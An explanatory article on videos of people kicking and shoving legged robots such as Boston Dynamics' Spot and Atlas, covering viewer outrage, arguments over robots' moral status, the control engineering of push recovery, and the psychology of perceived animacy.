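# Robot push tests that look like abuse: why viewers see pain, and whether legged robots have moral status

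## Push tests on legged robots and the outcry over their videos

In a push test, a person kicks, shoves or obstructs a robot to see whether it keeps its balance or finishes its task. The best-known push tests involve robots that walk on two or four legs and can therefore fall over, and films of these tests have circulated since at least 2006. The robots' makers present the films as demonstrations of stability, but many viewers see something closer to cruelty. Their complaints have led roboticists, journalists and philosophers to ask whether it can be wrong to kick a machine.

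### The Spot video of February 2015

On 9 February 2015 Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company that Google had bought in 2013, released "Introducing Spot", a two-minute film of a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. Spot weighed about 160 pounds (73 kg). In the film it walks through an office, climbs stairs and trots up hills. A man kicks it at the 26-second mark, and *A Robot That Just Won't Quit Even When It's Kicked* (Peralta, 2015) directed readers to that moment on the day of release. Boston Magazine's *Boston Dynamics Shares Video of New Robot ‘Spot’* describes two main kicks, one from the side in the office and a harder one outdoors that nearly knocks the robot over. Spot skids but stays on its feet.

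Discover's *This New Four-Legged Robot Is Basically Invincible* noted that the only information Boston Dynamics provided besides the video was a four-sentence description. Those sentences cover Spot's intended use, power supply, sensors and weight but don't mention the kicks. The Register's humorous *NERDS KICK PUPPY 'bot in brutal attack* said that the company wanted to show that Spot was stable and could recover from a momentary loss of balance. The video ended with a notice that no robots were harmed in making it, which suggests that someone at Boston Dynamics expected viewers to wince.

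Some viewers objected to a man kicking Boston Dynamics' robot Spot. Woollaston (2015), in a report for MailOnline, quoted a Twitter user who wrote, "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog seems wrong." A reader of the same site promised to kick the man if they ever met, and another Twitter user asked Boston Dynamics what the poor robots had ever done to deserve it. The Independent's *Robot dog* described a moment when Spot seems to cower and said the whirr of its machinery sounded something like whimpering, but attributed the cowering to projection and to the mechanism that keeps the robot upright. Other viewers dismissed the objections. One asked whether it was cruel to kick a hammer or a rock. Another wrote that a dog "feels, breathes, and remembers", whereas a robot is a piece of sheet metal.

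The size of the outcry is harder to establish than what people said. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) describes viewers as outraged and the reaction as wide-ranging and pervasive, while The Register at the time reported "yowls of not-so-serious outrage". The news stories each quote a handful of posts, some of them plainly jokes, so they are good evidence of the range of reactions but not of how common each one was.

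### Earlier and later videos

Boston Dynamics had kicked other robots on camera before Spot. Vice's *People Can’t Stop Kicking Robots*, published in the same month, called the kick the company's "signature move" and gathered older examples, including a clip in which testers used a wrecking ball. Vice asked the company for comment and got none.

The series goes back to BigDog, a larger four-legged robot. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it as a possible pack mule for troops on rough ground. In March 2006, *Drone Doggie Wobbles, Doesn't Fall Down* (2006) directed readers to footage of BigDog stumbling and regaining its footing, and quoted a New Scientist report that it could recover from "a hefty kick". A longer film reached a much bigger audience two years later, when a copy went up on YouTube on 17 March 2008. *Mike Grygorcewicz, BEET ’08*, Wentworth Institute of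 Technology's profile of BigDog engineers who had studied there, reports more than 2.5 million views that day and more than 11.1 million by the time of writing. In one scene a man tries to kick the robot over, and it skips back from the blow and rights itself. In another it slips on ice, and its legs bend and shift until it recovers.

The resemblance to an animal was deliberate. Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues, in *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*, gave the company's mission as building robots with the "mobility, autonomy and speed of living creatures". Andy String, an engineer in the Wentworth profile, recalled how difficult it had been to make BigDog react as an animal would, and how amazed he was when it did. Viewers who saw an animal in the film were responding to a likeness the engineers had worked hard to create, although the engineers were trying to copy only how animals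 move, not their capacity to feel.

In Scientific American's *Military robot dog cannot be knocked down*, a blogger called the kick the tensest moment of the BigDog film and admitted they couldn't help anthropomorphizing the robot, which means attributing human traits or mental states to it. A viewer who thinks Spot cowers after the kick does the same when they see its legs bend and its body drop and take the movement for fear.

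In late February 2016, a year after Spot, Boston Dynamics released a film of Atlas, an upright robot with two arms and two legs. In the film, a man with a hockey stick pushes Atlas about while it tries to pick up and move boxes. Eureka's *Boston Dynamics robot gets knocked down and then gets up again* describes how an employee shoves Atlas face first to the floor, and how after a moment it pushes itself up with its arms, gets to its feet and walks on. *Robot Lovers Say ‘Stop the Abuse!’* (Darrow, 2016) collects the tweets that followed. One person asked whether anyone else felt sad and begged the man to "Stop hitting that poor thing!" Several others joked that the robots would remember this when they took over.

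"Testing Robustness", from February 2018, introduced a new format in which a tester got in the way of a robot trying to open a door. The robot was SpotMini, a four-legged machine with an arm. In the scene-by-scene description by HEXUS, a technology site, a person in protective glasses uses a hockey stick to knock the robot's hand away from the door handle, pushes the door shut as the robot opens it, and then drags the robot backwards by its tail. This time Boston Dynamics explained the testing in text beside the video, which Mogg quoted for Digital Trends. The company wrote that tolerating such disturbances improves the robot's operation, and ended with "This testing does not irritate or harm the robot." Mogg could not tell whether the last sentence was an animal-welfare joke. HotHardware's *Boston Dynamics Spot Robot Dog Fights Back Against Its Abusive Human Handler* accepted the assurance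 but still warned readers that the scene was uncomfortable to watch.

By June 2019 the push-test videos were familiar enough to parody. The Next Web's *Hilarious robot revenge video parodies Boston Dynamics* (2019) reported on a "Bosstown Dynamics" clip by Corridor Digital, a visual-effects group, in which a robot gets tired of being kicked and takes revenge.

People have also attacked robots outside of tests. In August 2015 vandals wrecked hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had already crossed Canada and Europe, near the start of a trip across the United States. Küster and colleagues recount that people apologised to it on Twitter. In January 2025 a YouTube channel posted a 15-second clip of the streamers Kai Cenat and Fanum with a humanoid robot in a private home, where people kick and mock it. Researchers call such acts "robot abuse", a label for anything done to a robot that would count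 as abuse if done to a person or an animal. The label also covers the use of a hockey stick on the robot in the Atlas film. It describes what the act looks like, so researchers can use it without believing that the robot is harmed.

Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, apply the label to demonstrations and to bullying alike in their study of YouTube comments. They gathered their videos in May 2025 and recorded these figures for the clips of humanoid and dog-like robots with adult testers or attackers:

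| Video | Published by | Uploaded | Views | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot running, walking and taking a kick | News channel | 11 February 2015 | 485,449 | 305 |
| "Atlas, The Next Generation" | Boston Dynamics | 24 February 2016 | 40,738,208 | 47,104 |
| "Testing Robustness" | Boston Dynamics | 20 February 2018 | 34,215,515 | 16,018 |
| Robot dog in "extreme training" | Technology channel | 20 June 2024 | 643,759 | 1,071 |
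| Cenat and Fanum with a humanoid | Fan channel | 29 January 2025 | 18,485,213 | 11,029 |

The Spot figure is for a news channel's upload, so it is weak evidence about the audience of the company's own film. View counts also measure attention, not distress, because they include people who came to admire the engineering as well as those who came to complain. Tolj and colleagues add that context probably affects how viewers judge the blow, because they may find bullying in public troubling but accept a similar act in a demonstration as necessary testing.

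### PETA, Noel Sharkey and the case for dismissing the complaint

Journalists covering the Spot film asked the animal-rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) for comment. PETA's response appeared on 10 February in CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015). PETA said that it deals with actual animal abuse every day and "won't lose sleep over this incident". It added that kicking a four-legged robot is far better than kicking a real dog, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate". PETA mildly objected to the idea of the violence but did not suggest that Spot suffered.

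Three days later CNN published Phoebe Parke's report "Is It Cruel to Kick a Robot Dog?", which included PETA's statement and a comment from Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. "The only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain," he said. That sentence was widely quoted, but HotAir's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* includes a longer extract from his comments. As a roboticist, he thought the kick was an impressive test because robots usually fall over when kicked like that. He also warned that people who treat lifelike things cruelly are more likely to treat living things the same way. This warning is hard to reconcile with his claim about pain, because if kicking robots makes people more likely to hurt animals, that is a reason not to do it even if robots feel nothing.

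It was the short version that became the standard reply to the complaint. Within a month The Frailest Thing's *On the Moral Implications of Willful Acts of Virtual Harm* (2015), a blog essay, had spelled out the reasoning behind it in order to question it: mistreatment is unethical only if the robot can feel pain, a robot cannot feel pain, so nothing people do to robots is unethical. A more careful version of the dismissal has three lines:

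1. A person can wrong only a being that can feel.
2. This robot cannot feel.
3. So the kick wrongs nobody.

Anyone who damages another person's robot wrongs its owner, but Boston Dynamics was kicking its own machine, so no owner was wronged. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its two premises.

The claim that the robot cannot feel is a factual claim about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A dog is sentient if a kick causes pain that is bad for the dog, rather than only a signal that moves its legs. In *Could a robot feel pain?*, Amanda Sharkey (2025), who is not the Sharkey CNN quoted, distinguishes the experience of pain from a reflex response to an aversive stimulus and points out that people can only infer pain in others. A stagger therefore does not show that Spot is hurt. "Feel" in the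 three lines covers more than pain, because a being that could be frightened but not hurt would still be sentient.

The claim that a person can wrong only a being that can feel is a moral one, and examining the robot could not confirm it. It is a claim about which beings are moral patients, meaning beings that others can wrong and to which they owe consideration for those beings' own sake. A baby is a moral patient, but a parked car is not, because someone who scratches it wrongs only the owner.

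Even if both premises are true, they don't establish Noel Sharkey's claim that the kick could be unethical only if the robot felt pain. They show only that the kick wrongs nobody, and an act may be bad without wronging its target. Immanuel Kant took such a view of animals. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) explains that he denied that animals themselves deserved moral concern, but feared that people who abused them would develop cruel habits and go on to treat human beings badly. The same worry could apply to a robot that looks like a dog, if kicking it does change how people behave.

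### What viewers feel, what the robot feels and whether the act is wrong

Much of the argument over the videos confuses three questions: what viewers feel, what the robot feels, and whether the person who kicks it does wrong. Psychologists can find out what viewers feel by asking them, reading their comments or measuring their physical responses. What the robot feels, if anything, depends on how it works and what sentience requires, and viewers' distress does not make it more likely that Spot was in pain. Whether the kick is wrong is an ethical question. The answers to the first two questions may be relevant, but they do not settle it without a moral premise about whose feelings count and why.

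A Reddit user quoted by CNNMoney knew that Spot was not sentient but still expected "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it. This position is consistent if the guilt only describes the user's reaction and does not imply that the kick was wrong. The commenter who compared Spot to a hammer concluded that kicking it was not cruel because it could not feel, leaving unstated the moral premise that only something that feels can be treated cruelly. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, shifted attention to the person doing the kicking. In MIT Media Lab's *What Interacting With Robots Might Reveal About Human Nature*, an account of a talk she gave two years after the Spot film, she says: "We have to figure out what happens to us if we kick the robots."

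## What a legged robot does when it is pushed

A push tests a robot's controller, the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A robot can cross a flat laboratory floor by replaying a fixed sequence of joint movements, and on film this may look just like a walk that the controller corrects at every step. But if the robot is only replaying a sequence, a kick moves its body out of the position the sequence was designed for, so the next foot lands in the wrong place and the robot falls. To keep the robot up, the controller has to work out new movements from what the sensors measure after the kick.

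Some controllers that do respond to sensors have a milder version of this weakness. A controller trained to track a recorded motion can be too inflexible when a push drives the robot away from that motion, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *ADP*, a paper on humanoid walking.

Outside the laboratory, most disturbances come from something other than a kick, such as a slippery floor. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* describes a customer's site where Spot has to step over the edge of a liquid container without tripping or slipping, on a floor that may be wet or greasy. Engineers can't predict when a foot will slip there, but they can kick a robot at any time to see whether it copes with a sudden change that its controller did not plan for.

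### What engineers measure

The usual measure of a push is its impulse, the force multiplied by the time it acts. A force of 100 newtons acting for a tenth of a second gives an impulse of 10 newton-seconds (N·s). Dividing the impulse by the robot's mass gives the change in its speed, so the same kick disturbs a light robot more than a heavy one. Researchers typically report the largest impulse the robot withstood, the recovery rate (the share of pushes after which it stayed up) and the time or number of steps it needed to recover.

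A human kick is hard to repeat exactly. For *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) instead swung a 6 kg ball on a pendulum into the side of a 10.5 kg four-legged robot. With their controller, the trotting robot withstood an impulse of about 18.9 N·s, enough to change its speed by 1.8 m/s. With an established controller, it fell at about 10.5 N·s, usually during the first recovery step. When their controller failed, the robot usually fell later, after one or two successful steps.

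These tests can break the robot. During the experiments, one of its shanks snapped and its front right leg came off at the body twice. The real robot also performed worse than the simulated one, which could withstand a sideways velocity change of 2 m/s at any point in its stride. Chen and colleagues never reached that figure with the hardware. They attribute the gap partly to errors in estimating the robot's motion and partly to its legs colliding with each other.

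How strong a push a robot can withstand also depends on the push's direction, which a single figure doesn't show. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports more than 300 pushes on a two-legged robot from all around its body. The robot generally withstood stronger pushes to its back and sides than to its front. Reports that give only a force are harder to compare, because force alone does not determine how much a shove changes the robot's speed. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), for example, describes a four-legged robot that stayed up under sudden shoves of 85 to 100 newtons.

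The 2015 film of Spot came with no such measurements, so it shows that the robot recovered from those kicks, but not how hard a kick it could take.

### The balance loop

A robot that is recovering from a push repeats the same few operations many times a second:

1. Sensors measure how the robot is moving. An inertial sensor in the body measures its rotation and acceleration, and sensors in the legs measure the angle and speed of each joint.
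2. A program called the state estimator combines these readings into an estimate of the body's tilt and velocity. It has to infer the velocity, because neither kind of sensor measures it directly.
3. A planner uses the estimate to choose where the next feet should land and how the body should move in the meantime.
4. A lower-level controller calculates the torque, or turning force, that each joint motor should apply. The legs move, the sensors measure the result, and the loop starts again.

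On Chen and colleagues' robot, the state estimator and the torque controller ran 500 times a second and the planner 33 times a second. The planner compared recoveries with different numbers of steps and picked the one with the best calculated score. Boston Dynamics describes a related method for its commercial robot Spot. The method compared dozens of possible step plans in less than a millisecond and used the highest-scoring one. Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls with this method. The company has since added a trained neural network, partly because calculating so many plans took time and energy.

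In other robots, a neural network does the planner's job without choosing footholds explicitly. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, gave such a network control of all 12 of Spot's leg motors. Fifty times a second it outputs a target angle for each joint, and the foot lands wherever the resulting leg movement puts it. A simple formula turns the targets into torques:

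torque = 60 × (target angle − actual angle) − 1.5 × joint speed

The angles are in radians and the torque is in newton-metres. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that slows it down. A joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target gets a torque of 6 newton-metres towards it. If the joint is already moving towards the target at 2 radians per second, the damping term subtracts 3 newton-metres. So a leg bent by a kick will give a little and then straighten without snapping back.

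The network receives the body's estimated velocity, rotation and tilt, the joint angles and speeds, its own previous output and the speed at which an operator wants Spot to travel. None of these inputs represents a kick or the person kicking, so a kick affects the controller only by suddenly changing their values. A slip on a wet floor could change them in much the same way. This does not settle whether any such signal could amount to pain.

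### Where the foot has to land

To choose a foothold, engineers often model the robot as an upside-down pendulum. They treat all its mass as concentrated at one point, the centre of mass, which stays at a constant height above the ground and rests on a weightless leg. Shafiee-Ashtiani, Yousefi-Koma and colleagues (2016), in *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control*, give its equation of motion, which in one horizontal direction is:

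acceleration = ω² × (x − p), where ω = √(g/z)

Here x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, p is the position of the supporting point on the ground, z is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The further the centre of mass moves horizontally from the supporting point, the faster it accelerates away, like a broom tipping over on a palm.

A step moves the supporting point. If v is the body's horizontal velocity, the foot has to land at the capture point:

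capture point = x + v/ω

If the foot lands on the capture point, the body slows as it approaches and comes to rest above the foot. If the foot lands short of that point, the body passes over the foot and keeps falling. If the foot lands too far out, the body stops before reaching it and tips back.

The Spot of 2015 can serve as an example. The Register gave its mass as 72.5 kg. Suppose that its centre of mass was 0.6 m above the ground, that it was standing still with its supporting point directly below, and that the kick delivered 40 N·s. The last two figures needed are then:

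- speed gained: v = 40 / 72.5 ≈ 0.55 m/s
- pendulum constant: ω = √(9.81 / 0.6) ≈ 4.0 per second

The capture point is v/ω away, or about 0.14 m to the side. That is a short step, but the robot has to take it quickly. While the supporting point stays in place, its distance to the capture point grows by a factor of e^(ωt), where t is the time since the kick. After 0.2 seconds the factor is about 2.2, so the foot has to land about 0.31 m away. By then the body has moved 0.12 m and sped up from 0.55 to 0.74 m/s without another push. After 0.4 seconds the distance is about 0.69 m, more than the assumed height of the centre of mass, and one step may no longer be enough.

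In this example the distance doubles roughly every 0.17 seconds, so a delayed correction has to be much larger, which is why the recovery looks hurried. A smaller robot has even less time, because a lower centre of mass gives a larger ω. Chen and colleagues set the centre of mass at 0.29 m for the robot they hit with a pendulum, so its distance doubles about every 0.12 seconds.

The robot doesn't always need to step. Shafiee-Ashtiani and colleagues explain that a humanoid can recover by shifting the pressure under its feet if the capture point is still within the area its feet enclose. If the point is outside, the robot can swing its upper body to produce a counteracting rotation, or take a step. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid braced itself with its hands for pushes of 300 newtons or more. A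 four-legged robot with all its feet on the ground encloses a large area, so Spot might have absorbed the kick in the example without stepping.

The pendulum model leaves out the rotation of a four-legged robot's body and the movement of its legs. It also assumes that the robot is trying to stand still, which does not fit a trotting robot that balances first on one diagonal pair of feet and then on the other. Chen and colleagues therefore count such a robot as balanced if its controller can keep its movements within set limits, even if it never comes to rest. In their simulations of a bounding gait, the robot could take a forward push of only about 2.5 m/s when its front legs were on the ground and its rear legs in the air, but about 6 m/s slightly later, as the rear legs landed. The capture-point formula has no term for the stage of the stride, so it can't account for that difference by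 itself.

### Training with random pushes

Many recent controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that usually takes place in a simulator. A neural network, the policy, moves a simulated robot, and a formula, the reward function, scores the result. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring movements more likely. Boston Dynamics runs more than a million simulations to train the network it has added to Spot's controller.

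The reward function that Miller and colleagues used for Spot gives points for moving and turning at the requested speed. It takes points away if the body tilts, if a foot slips or hits the ground hard, or if the feet come too close together. It also penalizes abrupt changes in the network's output and large joint speeds, accelerations and torques. During training, the simulator pushes the robot at random by changing its velocity by up to 0.5 m/s forwards or backwards and up to 0.5 m/s sideways. The assumed kick on the 2015 Spot, at 0.55 m/s, would be slightly stronger than the hardest purely sideways push in training.

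A push lowers the robot's score only through its effects, such as by making the robot tilt or slow down. The published list of penalties has no separate entry for falling, but if the body or a leg touches the ground, the simulated trial ends and the robot can't earn any more points.

After training, engineers copy the network, but not the reward function, onto the real robot and normally leave the network's weights fixed. On the real Spot, Miller and colleagues' network receives the operator's command and estimates of the robot's motion but no reward, so a kick does not lower any score. Researchers can, however, continue training on a physical robot, which requires some way of scoring its performance.

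A fall can still affect later versions of the software. Boston Dynamics records falls in a fleet of test robots that runs day and night, and recreates the ones it can in simulation. Engineers can then use these simulated falls to retrain the policy before sending customers an update.

Recent figures from Lee and colleagues show how much the choice of reward matters. They trained four controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, and pushed the simulated robot from the front, the back and both sides. The first controller, "Vanilla RL", received only ordinary task rewards. The other three were also rewarded for resembling examples of walking that a computer had calculated in advance. AMP, an established method, compares the positions and movements of the joints. "Dynamics Reward" and the new method, ADP, compare physical quantities such as momentum, the forces on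 the feet and which feet are on the ground. ADP makes this comparison with a second neural network that learns to distinguish the robot's movements from the examples.

| Controller | Recovery rate at 99 N·s | Largest impulse with over 80% recovery | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RL | 5.5% | 49.5 N·s | 10.52 s |
| Dynamics Reward | 14.1% | 66.0 N·s | 9.73 s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 99.0 N·s | 4.76 s |
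| ADP | 91.4% | 115.5 N·s | 2.48 s |

An impulse of 99 N·s changed the simulated robot's velocity by 3 m/s, more than five times the change in the Spot example. A trial counted as a fall if the robot's torso touched the ground, or if its body dropped below 0.30 m or tilted more than about 53 degrees. When Lee and colleagues changed ADP's comparison to leave out which feet were on the ground, the recovery rate dropped from 91.4% to 30.5%. Much of what the training adds seems to be the timing of when each foot should take the robot's weight.

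The average times in the table include a fixed penalty for every fall, so they do not measure how long the weaker controllers took to recover successfully. The two figures for AMP also conflict, because recovering from 73.4% of pushes at 99 N·s does not meet the 80% standard at that impulse. Correcting this would probably increase ADP's lead. More importantly, all these results come from simulation. Lee and colleagues did push a real G1 by hand, but they present those trials as a demonstration, not a measurement.

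Figures from different papers may not be comparable even for the same robot. *RecoverFormer* (2026) also simulates the G1 and reports recovery from every push up to 10 N·s and from more than 68% of pushes between 25 and 30 N·s. Its test differed from the one used for ADP, whose results look far better. *RecoverFormer* applied a force to the torso for a tenth of a second instead of changing the robot's velocity instantly, and it counted a recovery only if the robot tilted by no more than 45 degrees and was standing stably again within 10 seconds. The torso tilted by about 7 degrees at 100 newtons and about 20 degrees at 250 newtons, and the swaying died away within 1 to 1.5 seconds.

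### Damage tests

In a damage test, engineers change a robot's body and see whether it can still move. The robotics company Skild AI published a series of these tests in September 2025. Its technical paper, *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), describes a single controller for many different robots and what happened when the researchers altered the robots' legs and wheels.

Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) describes a test in which a software override locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot. The robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs, and was walking again after two to three seconds. In another test, the company cut off the robot's lower legs, which removed four joints. The robot stepped on the spot at first, but after seven or eight seconds it was swinging its thighs much further and moving forward on the stumps,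 although a caption in the same paper puts the delay at tens of seconds. The paper reports that a robot using a controller trained for only one type of robot flipped over in the same test.

Other changes left the robot intact. When Liu and colleagues locked the wheels of a robot with both legs and wheels, it began to walk, and it went back to rolling when they unlocked the wheels. A robot with stilts on its legs took a few unsteady steps before it adjusted the timing and placement of its feet to the extra length.

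The network's weights stayed the same throughout, but it takes a record of recent sensor readings and commands as an input, and that record changed. If a command to turn a wheel no longer moves the robot, the record shows this and the network's next commands change. Liu and colleagues trained the network on about 100,000 simulated robots with different bodies so that it would produce movements suited to whatever body the record indicated. Most walking controllers use only a few hundred milliseconds of such history, but one version of this network can use about 18 seconds.

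The record can also carry over from one attempt to the next. When Liu and colleagues started a four-legged robot upright on its back legs, it fell on the first attempt but walked steadily on the third. Skild AI calls this learning from failure. This differs from the training in the simulator because the network receives its past readings and commands but no reward or penalty for falling.

The evidence for this ability is uneven. Liu and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on ten undamaged robots that it had not been trained on. On average, the robots covered 96% of the distance to a randomly placed target, compared with 99% for controllers trained on each robot separately. The damage tests on real robots are demonstrations, described without the number of attempts or the failure rate. Skild AI warns that robot videos shot under controlled conditions "create an illusion of competence",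 which applies to its own videos too.

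## Why a robot regaining its balance looks alive

People see life in almost anything that moves in the right way, including dots and triangles on a screen. Psychologists call this apparent aliveness animacy. Many of their experiments show movement without faces, fur or limbs, so the results suggest what viewers would see in a kicked robot even if it looked nothing like a dog.

### Life in dots and triangles

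In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023), a review of this research, reports that viewers called the shapes aggressive, shy or brave and told very similar stories about them. Young children do the same. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) quotes a three-year-old who watched a similar film and said that the daddy "didn't catch him, so he got mad and broke the house".

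Psychologists call the movement of living creatures biological motion. In 1973, Gunnar Johansson showed a moving person only as points of light at the main joints, such as the knees, ankles and elbows. *Distinct Biological Motion Perception in Autism Spectrum Disorder* explains that viewers see a living creature moving when all the points appear together, but not when they see one point alone or when the points are scrambled.

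Scrambled points still carry some information, because each one keeps its own path from a new position. *Understanding biological motion through the lens of animate motion processing* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Troje and Westhoff in which people could tell which way a scrambled figure was walking. They did much worse when the display was upside down, and inverting only the feet hurt their performance far more than inverting everything else. In another experiment, people rated upright point-light displays of a walking human, cat and pigeon as looking more alive than inverted ones, even when the points were scrambled.

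Troje and Westhoff proposed that the brain has a "life detector" that responds to such movements. A later version, the "Step Detector", focuses on feet moving below a body. *Comparing Biological Motion Perception in Two Distinct Human Societies* suggests that the decisive cue may be how sharply the feet accelerate up and down.

Even a shape without feet can look alive if it seems to move itself. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed people rectangles that stretched and contracted, and without prompting they described an animal crawling. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* recounts a later study in which Tremoulet and Feldman moved a single shape across an empty background. A change of speed and direction was enough to make it look alive, especially if the shape also turned to point along its new path. Viewers also see an animated disc as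 jumping if it rebounds with more energy than it could have kept from its fall.

An object that changes direction because something hits it does not normally look alive, according to work by Stewart that Torabian and Grossman review. This makes it hard to give a simple account of why the robots in push videos look alive, since viewers can see the boot or hockey stick that sets them moving.

Michotte's experiments on collisions show how the impression can return. When square A reaches square B and B moves off at once, people see A knock B away. If B starts moving more than about 140 milliseconds later, they no longer see A as the cause. If B leaves about twice as fast as A arrived, A seems only to trigger a movement that B makes by itself. In a later experiment, B started moving before A reached it and went much faster than A. People said B "runs away from the first", and some added that it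 was afraid.

### What a viewer sees after the kick

A kick sets the robot moving just as it would a crate. The crate then slides to a stop or tips over, whereas the robot stops its fall and straightens up with nothing visible pushing it back. Viewers who see it moving itself are right, because its battery and motors supply the energy. Seeing fear in its bent legs and lowered body is a further interpretation. The shape that seemed afraid in the collision experiment moved before anything touched it, but a robot with no sensors that detect an approaching foot can respond only after the kick lands. Its recovery is therefore closer to Michotte's triggering effect, which does not require fear.

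The direction of a robot's stagger may make it look more alive. Parovel reports that in experiments with two moving shapes, the main shape looked more alive when it moved away from the other than when it approached. A kick usually sends a robot away from the person kicking it, so a movement caused by the force of the kick can look like an escape.

The corrective steps add rapid foot movements beneath a body, which is what the Step Detector is supposed to pick up. They also change speed and direction abruptly. A viewer who doesn't know why the robot has to hurry may see a creature scrambling to save itself. The impression of effort is partly right, because a kick can make the motors work harder. A person who stumbles also feels the strain, but the movement doesn't show whether the robot does.

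When the robot goes back to what it was doing, it seems to have a goal. Adults and children identify unfamiliar blobs as living things if their movements are directed at a goal, and Torabian and Grossman cite an experiment in which viewers sympathised with circles struggling uphill. Viewers see a similar scene, with a visible opponent, when a man knocks a box away from an Atlas robot and the robot reaches for it again. They may call this persistence, although the robot may be following an instruction that has not changed. Spot's learned controller, for example, still has the same speed command after a kick, and it cannot choose to give up.

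In *Why We Sympathize with Robots, According to a Psychologist*, Williams connects his pity for Boston Dynamics' robots with a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Kiley Hamlin. Infants watched one shape climb a slope while a second helped it and a third got in its way. By six months, they preferred the helper to the hinderer. The tester with the hockey stick plays the hinderer's part. But the experiment measured which shape infants preferred, so it supports Williams's explanation only by analogy.

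These experiments tested movement without sound, so they don't explain why The Independent's reporter compared the motor noise to whimpering. He also wrote that the machinery "goes into overdrive" to keep Spot standing. If so, the whirr gets louder just when a real dog would yelp, and the timing may suggest pain more than the sound itself does. Showing viewers the same kick with the sound on and off would test this.

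### Seeing life and inferring it

Psychologists disagree about whether people see animacy directly or infer it so quickly that it feels like seeing. Those who think people see it point out that newborn babies and newly hatched chicks prefer to look at biological motion, and that tiny changes in timing can greatly alter the impression. They also compare the impression to a visual illusion, which persists after the viewer learns the truth. People describe Heider and Simmel's triangles as angry even though they know triangles have no feelings.

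Lance Rips is more sceptical. According to Parovel, he argues that viewers may match what they see to patterns stored in memory, and that this judgement can also be fast and automatic. Ratings and free descriptions can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a person may give the same answer after seeing life or after inferring it. Some researchers have therefore measured how well people perform a task. In one experiment, people had to spot a "wolf" chasing a "sheep" among other moving shapes. They failed when the wolf's heading was more than 30 degrees off a direct path to the sheep, even though it was still chasing.

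If people infer life from remembered patterns, the impression that Spot is alive should weaken for an engineer who has watched it stumble a thousand times. If the visual system produces that impression, Spot should still look alive to the engineer, who would stop drawing conclusions from it. Neither view implies that people can see fear the way they see movement. A person may see at once that something is moving itself and still have to guess why.

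### The robot in the Russian shop

A video from an electronics shop in Saratov shows how quickly viewers make that guess. The retailer, Volga Store, posted it on Instagram on 31 August 2026, and it spread in September. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* describes a customer offering his hand to a humanoid robot that the shop presents as a consultant named Semyon. The robot doesn't take it, and the man gives it a light push. It then moves towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, until a worker grabs it from behind. No injuries were reported.

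Viewers gave the robot a motive. One quoted by The Free Press Journal said that the robot "has its pride too", and another said that it had tried to stay calm before giving in to its anger. Many of the comments were jokes, so people may not have believed the robot was angry, but its movements suggested that story to them. Straight after a refused handshake, which already looked like the start of a quarrel, the robot turned on the person who had touched it.

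Mint suggests the robot may have been trying to regain its balance. That could explain a sudden leg movement, but it fits the whole sequence poorly. A push from the front tips the robot backwards, so its first step should take it away from the customer. It might lurch forwards later if it overcorrected, but balance alone would not explain why it kept following him.

The other possibilities include a faulty sensor, remote control and a staged advertisement. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*, a Czech news report, notes that the shop often uses the robot in its publicity, including a series in which it goes on a date. The shop said that the robot was undergoing a "restart of emotions". If someone was steering the robot, viewers who saw an intention behind the kick were right, but the intention was the operator's.

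### Experiments that change a robot's movement

To test whether movement alone changes how alive a robot looks, researchers have given the same robot different movements. The published experiments mostly use robots that don't walk. *MOFU* (2025) tested a fluffy robot that can expand and contract its whole body. In three experiments, different groups of people judged the robot alone, in a pair, or travelling across the floor. Expanding and contracting made it look more alive, but adding rotation had no further effect, and two robots together looked no more alive than one.

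*Collaborating eye to eye* shows the size of such an effect most clearly. People rated one robot making three arm gestures, and its average animacy score was 2.46 with its hands on its hips, 2.85 with its arms crossed and 2.95 with its arms spread wide. The gesture accounted for 18% of the variation in scores left after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared = .18), which is a large effect by the usual conventions. The viewing angle made no difference.

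A robot's reaction to touch is closer to a push test. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) compared three ways for a skin-covered robot arm to pull back from a person's touch. Participants rated a "uniform" reflex highest for animacy, or how alive it seemed, and significantly higher than one of the two alternatives. They also found it natural, but did not find its movement proportional to their touch. A reaction may therefore look alive without matching the force that causes it, as in Michotte's triggering effect.

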